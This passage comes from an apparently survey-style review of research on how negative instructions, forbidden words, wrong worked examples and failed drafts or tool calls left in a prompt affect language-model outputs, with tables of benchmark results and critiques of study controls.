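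The forbidden word became more likely immediately after the ban, and longer distractors strengthened the effect. Semantic distractors produced the most rebound overall, while repetition helped suppression. The researchers suggest that repeated text may reinforce suppression in the early layers, but they did not test this. The difference may also come from ordinary word association. A sentence about cows and pigs makes other farm animals, including sheep, more likely with or without a ban, whereas repetition introduces few new associations. Repetition did not help in every model. In Qwen3-14B, the peak was about as high after repetition as after semantic distractors.

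A second experiment measured how sharply each model distinguishes a neutral mention of a concept from a negative one. The models with the sharper distinction had the more persistent rebound, although one might expect a model that registers the "not" more clearly to obey it better. The nine models differ in size, age and training data, so this correlation could have many causes.

The researchers also traced the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct by testing each of its more than 1,000 attention heads, the units that perform attention within each layer. About 27% of the heads contributed to rebound, 30% to suppression, and the rest were neutral. Most of the effects were tiny, but a few heads shifted the forbidden word's logit by as much as 4, enough to change its odds by a factor of about 55. Early layers suppressed the word, and a small set of heads in the middle layers amplified it again. *Semantic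 Gravity Wells* instead places the decisive step in the last layers and attributes the push towards the word mainly to the feed-forward parts. The two studies used different models and methods, so each could be right about its own model, but there is no agreed mechanism yet.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* is the strongest support here for the claim that bans backfire, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in the assistants people use. Five of the nine models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) were never trained to follow instructions. For them, "do not mention sheep" is mostly text containing "sheep", and words that have just appeared tend to appear again. Developers can train models to obey such bans, and one of the models with extensive post-training, gpt-oss-20b, went against the trend the researchers saw across model sizes. They suspect that its synthetic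 training data or its architecture caused this.

### Traces of the forbidden word

A forbidden word can also be represented in a model's activations without appearing in its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched a pattern for that word as they wrote. For every Claude model in the experiment, the match was weaker after "don't think about" than after "think about", but still above the baseline.

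Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar test with a new tool. For each word in the vocabulary, the tool finds the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. When Claude was told not to think about a concept, it showed less of that concept's pattern than when it was told to think about it, but much more than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

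Further runs of that experiment help separate the effect of naming a concept from the effect of the "not". Mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it, and "don't think about" reduced the activation less than "ignore" did. Naming the concept seems to cause most of the increase in activation, and the negation seems to reverse part of it. The remaining activation may be useful. In one task, the model needed the concept's pattern in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but not to name it. If that is typical, finding a forbidden word active inside the model doesn't show that the ban is failing.

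Ramnauth and Scassellati ran the most direct test of the psychological analogy in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added either nothing, a request to include the white bear, a ban on the white bear, or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. They tested 17 concepts in 136 contexts, then trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a concept is present.

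A full ironic effect would require the ban to leave a stronger trace than the request, which it generally didn't. In the last layer, the probes' average score was 0.87 after a request, 0.85 after a ban and 0.26 when the concept was absent. In one analysis, which used only the prompt's last token, the ban did score higher in an early layer, at 0.67 compared with 0.37 for the request. But the sample ban ends with "white bear", while the sample request ends with "in the description", so the word order may explain the difference.

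High scores after a ban are not very surprising when the prompt names the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also forbade concepts by description, for example by calling a polar bear a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The average score with these descriptions was 0.55, compared with 0.14 when the concept was absent and 0.77 when it was requested. The three conditions ranked in the same order in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. These results show that the name can't be the whole explanation, but the description still refers to the bear.

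For the generated text, they report that the model used the forbidden term in 0% of outputs after a ban, 10% without any instruction and 48% after a request. But they excluded outputs that broke the ban, leaving only 375 of 408. If all 33 missing outputs were violations, the true rate after a ban was 8%, only slightly below the 10% with no instruction.

The remaining outputs were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written without any instruction (similarity scores of 0.284 and 0.275). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as the concept leaking into the text. But outputs written after a ban on something unrelated were closer still, at 0.299. That group still included outputs that named the concept, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that naming the forbidden concept, rather than adding any prohibition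 at all, caused the increase in similarity.

### How far the white bear analogy holds

The evidence that thought suppression backfires in people is weaker than its reputation. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) concludes that suppression usually works while people are attempting it. The unwanted thought can become more frequent during the attempt if people are under mental load, such as a second task. Rebound is a separate effect, in which the thought becomes more frequent after people stop trying to suppress it. Many experiments have failed to find rebound, and in one meta-analysis it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for small-study bias.

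The experiments on models measure the forbidden word while the ban is still in the prompt, so the effect that *Don't Think of the White Bear* calls rebound corresponds to the human effect under mental load. Testing for rebound itself would require lifting the ban partway through a conversation, then comparing how often the word appears with how often it appears in a conversation that never had the ban.

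The controls differ too. In the standard human experiment, the control group also hears about the white bear, because participants have to signal whenever they think of it. The experiment therefore compares telling people to suppress a thought with only mentioning it. The claim that bans backfire compares a ban with no mention at all, so a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

In Wegner's explanation, one mental process makes an effort to find other things to think about, while another effortlessly checks for the forbidden thought. The checking keeps that thought accessible when the effort lapses. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may likewise have to keep a concept active to check its output against the ban. This fits the finding that Claude needs the concept's pattern to avoid mentioning the concept. The effortful process has no obvious counterpart in a transformer,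 since distracting text changes which words are likely to come next but doesn't tire the model.

### Playing Taboo

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess, but can't use certain forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, write clues for 194 Italian cards. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before its answer.

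The researchers compared four conditions. In the baseline, the models received no information about the forbidden words. In the second, the prompt listed the words and banned them along with anything from the same root. In the third, software blocked forbidden words during generation, either by ruling out the relevant tokens in advance or by backing up whenever the model completed a forbidden word. In the fourth, tested only on Gemma, the researchers altered the model's activations at each step to steer them away from the forbidden concepts, without naming the words in the prompt.

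| Condition | Gemma: clues with an exact forbidden word | Gemma: valid clues | gpt-oss without reasoning: clues with an exact forbidden word | gpt-oss without reasoning: valid clues | Correct human guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 52.1% | 34.0% | 55.2% | 24.7% | Not reported |
| Ban in the prompt | 2.6% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 72.2% | 23% |
| Blocking during generation | 0% | 96.4–98.5% | 0% | 82.0–82.5% | 38% |
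| Steering the activations | 31.4% | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested | 31% |

Bans in the prompt worked well here, even though they showed the model every forbidden word. gpt-oss did even better with written reasoning, going from 45.9% exact violations to 1.0%. The reasoning may not explain all of that improvement, because Candussio and colleagues added a penalty on repeated tokens only in that setting. Common software for this also penalizes tokens that appear in the prompt, which would include the forbidden words.

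These results support incomplete suppression, although the suppression is nearly complete for Gemma. However, they measure how often the models used forbidden words, not how probable those words were. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a ban could have made a forbidden word more probable without it appearing in the output, as long as another word remained more probable. Taboo also lets a model describe a word without using it, whereas the prompts in *Semantic Gravity Wells* ask for a single word and forbid the obvious one. This may be why so many more violations occur there.

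Models that obey a ban in the prompt seem to write less useful clues. People guessed the target from 23% of the clues written under a ban (15 of 64) and from 38% of those written with blocking (24 of 63), but chance could account for the gap. Candussio and colleagues think that an instructed model becomes overcautious and puts too little information in its clues, whereas blocking forces it to find a precise paraphrase.

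With Gemma as the guesser, the target was among the ten most likely answers for 24.7% of Gemma's own unrestricted clues, and the ban reduced this to 11.3%. Some of that drop is expected, because unrestricted clues can use the most helpful words. But gpt-oss without reasoning showed no drop, with 17.5% before the ban and 18.6% after it. Blocking also had drawbacks. When gpt-oss wrote without reasoning, 17.5% of its blocked clues gave away the target word, compared with 3.1% under the ban in the prompt. Steering Gemma's activations led it to slip out of Italian in 45% of the clues that people saw.

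## Benchmark tests: wrong worked examples in the prompt

A negative demonstration usually shows the model a mistake on a different problem from the one it has to solve, whereas the bans in the last section named a word that the answer might contain. Researchers have tested negative demonstrations mainly on arithmetic and logic problems, and they count correct answers instead of measuring probabilities. As with bans, the model isn't trained on the wrong answer, but the studies differ in whether the wrong answer is labeled as wrong and whether the prompt also includes a right one.

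Most of these tests use chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few solved problems with the reasoning written out, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering a new problem.

### Wrong reasoning without a label

If models copied whatever reasoning they saw, bad reasoning in the prompt's worked examples should ruin their answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, mainly on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. They used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and rewrote the reasoning in all eight worked examples by hand to make it bad.

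In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. Nothing in the prompt warned the model that the reasoning was invalid, and seven of the eight final answers were still right.

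The model solved 15.4% of the test problems when the examples gave only answers, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning kept over 80% of the performance, but that figure includes performance the model could reach without any reasoning in the examples. Invalid reasoning kept about 73% of the gain over answer-only examples, and about 76% on Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that each need several steps.

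The model seldom imitated the bad logic. When its final answer was right, its reasoning was nearly always sound, and when the answer was wrong, its mistakes were of the same types as those it made after valid examples. But it did imitate other flaws. When the reasoning in each example concerned different people and numbers from the example's question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the resulting outputs, and in 15 of them the model's reasoning didn't match its own question either. Scrambling the order of the steps cut accuracy to 23.1%.

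Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly show the model what sort of text to write (ordered steps about the question), while the ability to reason comes from earlier training. Their results for other models fit this. Text-davinci-003's score dropped only from 54.5% with valid reasoning to 51.5% with invalid reasoning. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to this kind of problem, scored 63.8% with valid reasoning and 64.4% with invalid reasoning.

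So an unlabelled mistake in a worked example does limited damage, at least when most of the final answers are right. But a model that learns so little from the logic of its examples may not learn much from a labelled mistake either.

### Contrastive chain-of-thought

Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, added the label and put a right answer next to the wrong one. To make the wrong reasoning automatically, they took a correct explanation, used software to find the numbers, equations and names in it, and shuffled their positions. Their illustration of a prompt has four parts, paraphrased here:

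1. **Question:** James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. How many pages is that per year?
2. **Explanation:** He writes 3 × 2 = 6 pages to each friend per week, which makes 6 × 2 = 12 pages per week in all and 12 × 52 = 624 per year.
3. **Wrong explanation:** He writes 12 × 52 = 624 pages to each friend per week, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 pages per week in all and 6 × 2 = 12 per year.
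4. **New question:** James has 30 teeth. A dentist drills 4 of them and caps 7 more than he drills. What percentage of the teeth does he fix?

The wrong explanation contains the same equations as the right one, but in the wrong places. The result is far from correct, since it has someone sending each friend 624 pages a week but only 12 pages in the whole year.

The experiments used four such examples and a single model, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

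| Benchmark | Examples with answers only | With right reasoning | With right and wrong reasoning | Gain from adding wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 | 9.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 4.0 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 10.4 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 | 14.4 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 13.6 |
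| Bamboogle (factual questions) | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 | 16.0 |
| StrategyQA (factual questions) | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 | 10.4 |

These gains are large, but the baseline looks weak. On SVAMP, ASDiv and StrategyQA, correct reasoning did worse than answers alone. *Large Language Models are Contrastive Reasoners* (Yao, 2024) tests a method in which the model writes both a right and a wrong answer to the problem it is solving. It also reports results for ordinary chain-of-thought prompts on a slightly later GPT-3.5-Turbo. Those prompts scored 81.0% on SVAMP, and against that baseline the 14.4-point gain would almost disappear. On GSM8K they scored 71.1%, which would leave a gain of about 8 points. The comparison is rough because the model version and the test samples differ.

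It is also doubtful that the model was learning which mistakes to avoid. In a preliminary test, Chia and colleagues tried adding five kinds of wrong explanation, and all five beat right reasoning alone. Handwritten invalid reasoning, which most resembles a real mistake, helped least, raising accuracy on GSM8K from 69.2% to 76.0%. Explanations on an irrelevant subject, such as a calculation about a woman's hair under the chocolate question, raised it to 80.2%, though a warning against that kind of mistake can't have been much use to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers didn't test a second right explanation in place of the wrong one, so the longer prompt might account for some of the gain.

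A later test on GPT-3.5-Turbo left out the correction and found no benefit from showing a failure. In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) gave the model one solved problem and one of its own failures on a different problem, and told it to learn from the first and avoid the mistakes in the second. A prompt with two solved problems, chosen for their similarity to the new question, did better on four benchmarks and equally well on three. On SVAMP, it scored 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for the prompt that included a failure.

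### The dispute over explanations

A teacher who shows a class a wrong solution normally says where it went wrong. Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, argue that prompts need this too. Their worked examples contain a wrong solution, a description of the error, and then the right solution. In their illustration, Jane visits a bookstore on the 16th of every month from October 2009, and the wrong solution puts her fifth visit in March instead of February. (The description of the error then gives the wrong year for the visit, 2009 instead of 2010.)

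The idea came from their analysis of a one-layer transformer that infers a linear rule from $D$ worked examples. Random noise in the examples' final answers adds an error that vanishes faster than $1/D$, whereas noise in the intermediate steps adds an error that remains however many examples there are. This is a reason to focus on the steps, but the noise in the analysis isn't labelled as wrong, so the result doesn't show that including wrong steps with such labels helps.

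Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, reached the opposite conclusion about explanations. They compared prompts with eight correct solutions, prompts that put a wrong solution before each correct one, and prompts that also explained each error. On average, the models did best when the prompt showed the wrong solutions without explaining the errors.

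| | Cui and colleagues | Alazraki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the test of explanations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Seven, including Llama 3 70B and four Command models |
| Tasks | Four language and logic tasks, and GSM8K | Four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K |
| Source of the mistakes | Written by hand | Weaker language models |
| Source of the explanations | Written by hand | GPT-4 |
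| Average change from adding unexplained mistakes | +1.0 points | +1.6 points |
| Average change from adding explained mistakes | +2.9 points | −0.3 points |

Both studies found that adding unexplained mistakes gave a small average gain compared with prompts containing only right solutions. The averages for Cui and colleagues cover their five tasks, and those for Alazraki and colleagues cover the solving of new problems. Unexplained mistakes lowered accuracy on only two of Cui and colleagues' five tasks, by 0.3 and 0.5 points, or about one question each, although Cui and colleagues write that such mistakes may confuse the model. On GSM8K, which both studies used, unexplained mistakes raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 81.0% to 82.9%, and explaining them added another half a point.

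The real disagreement is over what the explanation adds. Handwritten explanations may be better than GPT-4's, or explanations may help more with shuffled objects and ambiguous pronouns than with arithmetic, where a model can find the error by comparing the two solutions. Alazraki and colleagues have some evidence that models can do this. They asked models to judge answers to GSM8K problems and explain their verdicts, and four people rated the explanations from 0 to 2. The average rating was 0.68 when the prompt had only right solutions, 0.98 when it also had unexplained mistakes, and 1.01 when the mistakes were explained. Nobody has tested handwritten and GPT-4 explanations on the same models and tasks, so the question is open.

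An explanation of a mistake also contains right information, because it usually describes the correct step. Cui and colleagues didn't test whether the same amount of extra correct reasoning would have helped as much. Alazraki and colleagues ran a similar control for their unexplained mistakes by giving models fourteen right solutions instead of eight, which made the prompt about as long as the one with eight wrong and eight right solutions. Across all their tasks, the prompt with mistakes still did better in more than 80% of the comparisons. But those tasks include judging and correcting wrong answers, where you would expect seeing wrong answers to help.

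When models solve new problems, adding more right solutions to the prompt produces much of the same gain as adding mistakes in the most striking cases. The newer Command R+ solved 75.6% of GSM8K problems with eight right solutions, 86.3% when the prompt also included mistakes, and 85.2% when it included six more right solutions instead. The original Command R+ went from 69.7% to 79.9% with mistakes and to 77.2% with more right solutions. At least three of the seven models did better on GSM8K with the extra right solutions than with the mistakes. The original Command R did worse with mistakes than with right solutions alone on three of the four benchmarks, and on ASDiv it fell from 77.6% to 70.1%.

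A stricter control in the same paper used a prompt with two right solutions to every example problem. Command R+ scored 76.9% on GSM8K with this prompt, against 81.1% with one wrong and one right solution. Including a wrong solution also raised its scores on the other two benchmarks in this test, by 0.5 and 2.7 points. This is the best evidence here that a wrong answer can add something a second right one doesn't, though it comes from one model in a preliminary experiment.

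Cui and colleagues also report that a model's own mistakes make better examples than handwritten ones. They tested this on only one task, answering questions about a table of penguins, and people still wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 89.0% with the models' own mistakes and 87.7% with handwritten ones, Gemini Pro 85.6% and 82.9%, and DeepSeek 67B 88.4% and 82.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.3% whatever the prompt. These differences are hard to trust because the choice of example questions had a larger effect. With no mistakes in the prompt, changing the example questions raised DeepSeek 67B's score on this task from 74.0% to 81.5%.

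### When corrections make things worse

Showing the right answer beside the wrong one doesn't necessarily help. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) tested this with four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 text classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each of the eight examples in the prompt showed a text, the label the model had first given it, and the true label. The prompt then gave a new text with the model's first guess and asked for the final label.

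When all the first guesses in the examples were right, the models did about as well as with ordinary examples. They did worse as more of the examples contained a corrected error, and the deficit was statistically significant when at least 25% of the examples did. A preliminary run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the corrections confuse the models about the task. Another possibility is that the models follow a pattern in the corrections. If every first guess in the prompt is wrong, the final label always differs from the guess, and a model that follows this pattern will change its own guess even when it was right. The pattern of correction would then be priming the model, rather than any particular wrong label. A prompt that showed the corrected examples but left out the guess for the new text would help distinguish these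 explanations.

### Using mistakes without showing them

Some recent methods learn from wrong answers but keep them out of the final prompt. Liang and colleagues use failures only to choose which right answers to show. They have GPT-3.5-Turbo attempt half of a dataset and sort the problems into those it solved and those it failed. For a new question, they find the most similar failed problem, and then the solved problem most similar to that one. The prompt leaves out the failed problem and includes the solved one, along with a second solved problem chosen either in the same way or for its similarity to the new question.

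The method's better version on each of the seven benchmarks scored higher than prompting with two similar solved problems. But similar problems are a poor baseline, because randomly chosen ones did as well or better on every benchmark. The method's gain over random examples was 0.2 to 2.3 points on six benchmarks and 7.3 points on the seventh, which asks for the last letters of a series of words.

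The method may work because the detour makes the examples less similar to the question. Liang and colleagues could have tested this by taking the same detour through a solved problem instead of a failed one, but they did not. Results from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also give some reason for doubt, because they found no improvement when they filled ordinary prompts with texts that the model had first misclassified and showed only the true labels.

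*Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a model's mistakes into short written rules. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each problem five times, once in the original wording and four times in rewordings. The method treats the most common answer as right and the others as wrong, so it needs no answer key. The model then compares an answer from each group and writes one rule about what to do and one about what to avoid. The prompts for later problems include up to 30 stored rules of each kind.

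One pair of rules comes from a problem in which Henry and three friends share some pizzas. The "do" rule is to divide by the number of people, including Henry, and the "avoid" rule is not to divide by the three friends alone. An "avoid" rule is a negative constraint that describes a type of mistake without including the wrong number it produced.

| Prompt | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rules | 82.49% |
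| Both kinds of rule | 87.49% |
| "Avoid" rules only | 87.19% |
| "Do" rules only | 86.88% |
| Both kinds, chosen at random | 87.41% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that "avoid" rules contribute more than "do" rules, but on GSM8K the difference is about four of the 1,319 test problems. Either kind of rule alone gives nearly the whole gain there, so the "avoid" rules are not essential. The rules also don't have to fit the problem, since the model solves about one fewer problem when given random rules.

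The "avoid" rules mattered more on a set of open-ended finance questions, which the researchers scored by word overlap with a reference answer. The score was 0.225 without rules and 0.286 with both kinds. Removing the "avoid" rules lowered it to 0.267, while removing the "do" rules lowered it only to 0.281. But the "wrong" answers here were the half that least resembled the model's own first answer, so these rules may not describe errors at all.

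Even on their own, the "avoid" rules don't isolate the effect of learning from mistakes. The warning about Henry's friends contains the same correct information as the "do" rule, which is that Henry should be counted. A better test would have the model write its rules from right answers only and check whether accuracy falls.

### Worked examples in stronger models

Most of these studies used models that were old by 2026, and worked examples of any kind may have little effect on newer models. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested correct examples on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. The larger Qwen2.5 models usually did as well or better without examples, while weaker or older models such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B did better with examples.

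Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from scoring errors. Common testing software took the last number in a GSM8K response as the answer. The prompt asked for the answer in a box, and the software misjudged responses that mentioned another number after it. Examples steered models towards a format the software could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the prompt without examples did best.

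They also replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", which in most cases barely changed the results. They didn't test wrong examples, but if a model performs about as well with half of each example missing, one faulty step is unlikely to teach it much or hurt its performance much.

Written rules may work better, because Cheng and colleagues found that the models relied mainly on the instructions in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 83.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition with Zheng and colleagues' method and 70.0% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, a difference of four problems out of 30. The tests that removed one kind of rule at a time used only Llama 3.1 8B, so it is unknown how much the "avoid" rules contributed to DeepSeek-V3.2's result.

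## Controlled tests: failed attempts left in the context

Worked examples from other problems have little effect on newer models, but a wrong attempt at the same problem the model has to solve can have a large effect. Prompts often contain such attempts. When a chat user replies "that's wrong, try again", the first answer stays in the conversation. Some software has a model improve its own drafts over several rounds, and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps) work from a log that includes their failed steps. In these cases the wrong answer is part of the prompt, so no training loss is computed on it, and it usually has no right answer next to it.

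### Contextual drag

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, so it could in principle find the mistake in a draft and avoid it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 reasoning models. (They are not the team behind *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*.) The eight tasks were four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of exam questions, a test of reasoning about code, and a number puzzle. They ran the commercial models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, only on the mathematics because of the cost.

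To get realistic mistakes, they first had eight open-weight models answer every problem. The three best models on each task supplied the drafts. They kept a problem only if those three models had produced at least two right and two wrong answers to it. This left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school contest, and between 13 and 653 problems in each of the other sets.

Each model then answered each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The prompt contained instructions to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and write a new solution if necessary, reusing any sound ideas, but no warning that the drafts were wrong. The table shows the percentage of right answers on the AIME 2024 problems for six of the models.

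| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

With one wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B lost about two-thirds of its right answers, while GPT-5 lost one of 142. GPT-5 did drop about 6 points with one draft on two of the other mathematics sets. But on problems from a 2024 Harvard-MIT contest, two wrong drafts raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21.9% to 27.0% and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 5.1% to 9.8%. The drafts came from stronger models, so even a failed draft may have contained better ideas than these two models would have had without it.

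The effect looks larger on the selected problems than it would on a whole test, because these are the ones good models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. If the drafts made no difference on the other 20 AIME problems, the 34-point loss for GPT-OSS-20B would shrink to about 11 points over the full contest. However, a second attempt is also most worthwhile on the selected problems.

Part of the damage comes from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but kept the wrong draft, GPT-OSS-20B's score on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 41.3%, recovering about 70% of its loss. But the instruction alone can't be the cause, since the same model scored 73.1% when it had to check a correct draft. Some models also did worse without the instruction. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% with no draft,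 49.4% when it had to check a wrong one, and 39.4% when it saw the wrong draft without having to check it. The study has no control with an irrelevant draft of the same length, which would have helped separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the extra text.

The effect can build up over several rounds. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own answers, whereas taking the most common answer from a growing number of separate attempts made it more accurate.

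### Measuring how closely an answer follows the draft

Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a model is following the draft, since a confusing prompt could lower it too. The number puzzle, the Game of 24, allows a more direct test. The player has to make 24 from four given numbers, using each once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change relabels, inserts or deletes one number or operation.

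Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2), which makes 25. The answer (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) makes 24 and differs from the draft only in the middle operation, so the distance is 1. The answer (6 × 2) + (3 × 4) also makes 24, but it differs from the draft in three places (4 becomes 2, − becomes ×, and 2 becomes 4), so the distance is 3. Both answers are right, so a short distance is a sign of the draft's influence, not an error.

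Cheng and colleagues found that models' answers were closer to a wrong draft when it was in the prompt than when it wasn't. This was still true after they deleted the permission to reuse sound ideas. So the models carried over some of the draft's structure even when they didn't copy its answer. Accuracy also fell, from 78.3% to 41.6% for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Labelling the draft as wrong

The models might have failed to notice the mistakes. To test this, the researchers rewrote the prompt to tell the models repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. Separately, they took the responses to the unlabelled drafts and kept only those in which the model itself had judged the draft wrong. The table gives the percentages for the AIME 2024 problems.

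| Model | No draft | Unlabelled wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |

Whether the label helps depends on the baseline. Across six open-weight models and eight tasks, accuracy with the labelled draft was higher than with the unlabelled one in 39 of 48 comparisons, but lower than with no draft at all in 42 of 48. Cheng and colleagues stress the comparison with no draft and conclude that an external warning is not enough. For someone who can't remove the draft, the comparison with the unlabelled draft matters more, and it favours adding the label.

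The main exception is GPT-OSS-120B, which the label made worse on all four mathematics sets. The label worked best on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where five of the six models scored higher with a labelled wrong draft than with none. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 70.6% to 80.5%. Ruling out one answer helps more on a multiple-choice question than in a mathematics contest, where nearly all other numbers remain possible.

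The results for self-detected errors are harder to interpret. Nemotron-32B and its 7-billion-parameter version recovered fully on all four mathematics sets and did better than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its score with no draft. But a model is more likely to spot the error in a draft when it can already solve the problem, so keeping only these responses favours problems the model would have solved anyway. The poor results for GPT-OSS-20B are therefore stronger evidence than the good results for Nemotron.

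### Cleaning the context or retraining the model

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model cleaned up the draft before using it, either by revising it or by filtering it. To filter it, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, kept only the draft steps that were correct and fit the plan, and then solved the problem with those steps in the prompt.

On the AIME 2024 problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 52.5% with revised drafts and 53.1% with filtered ones, about the same as with no draft. These prompts left out the instruction to check, so the fair comparison is with the 41.3% it scored without that instruction, not the 17.5% it scored with it. On the science questions, the same model scored 26.7% with unaltered drafts, 33.3% with revised ones, 43.7% with filtered ones and 47.0% with no draft. Both methods at least double the computation, and starting again without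 the draft would often have done as well.

The second remedy was imitation training. The researchers built 80,000 examples for GPT-OSS-20B, half with a right draft and half with a wrong one. They trained the model to confirm a right draft and reuse its answer. For a wrong draft, they trained it to identify an error and then continue with a solution that it had written earlier without seeing any draft. They wanted the model to learn to start afresh after finding a mistake.

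With one wrong draft in the context, the training raised accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three mathematics sets. With a right draft, the training lowered accuracy by 22 to 28 points. The untrained model did better than the trained one on all four sets when the prompt left out the instruction to check. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right final answers raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

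A wrong idea in a model's own reasoning can also hold it back. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave models rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a phrase. They stopped two Qwen models at points where each had identified a conflict between a clue and its current answer. The model then continued either with all its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a short summary of the evidence and the conflict.

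When the current answer was wrong, removing the earlier reasoning reduced how often Qwen 3.8 Max kept that answer from 47.7% to 9.1% of cases, and how often Qwen 3.7 Plus did from 56.7% to 25.0%. But the share of these cases that ended with the right answer rose only from 11.4% to 15.9% for Max and from 10.0% to 18.3% for Plus, so the models usually gave up the wrong answer without finding the right one. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors when the current answer had been right.

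### Repeated tool calls

Agents often get stuck repeating a failed tool call. A tool call is a line of code that a model writes to use a tool, for example to save a file. The software around the model normally adds the failed call and its error message to the log, on the assumption that this will stop the model from repeating the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

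Gumaan took correct calls to simulated office tools, introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument, and measured how probable each faulty call was in three contexts. Let $P_0$ be its probability before anyone has tried it, $P_N$ its probability when the log contains the call and a neutral reply ("Call recorded"), and $P_F$ its probability when the log contains the call and a real error message. Then

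$$\log\frac{P_F}{P_0} = \log\frac{P_N}{P_0} + \log\frac{P_F}{P_N}$$

The first term on the right, the copying term, is the effect of having the call in the log at all. The second, the meaning term, is the effect of learning that the call failed. If error messages worked as intended, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term.

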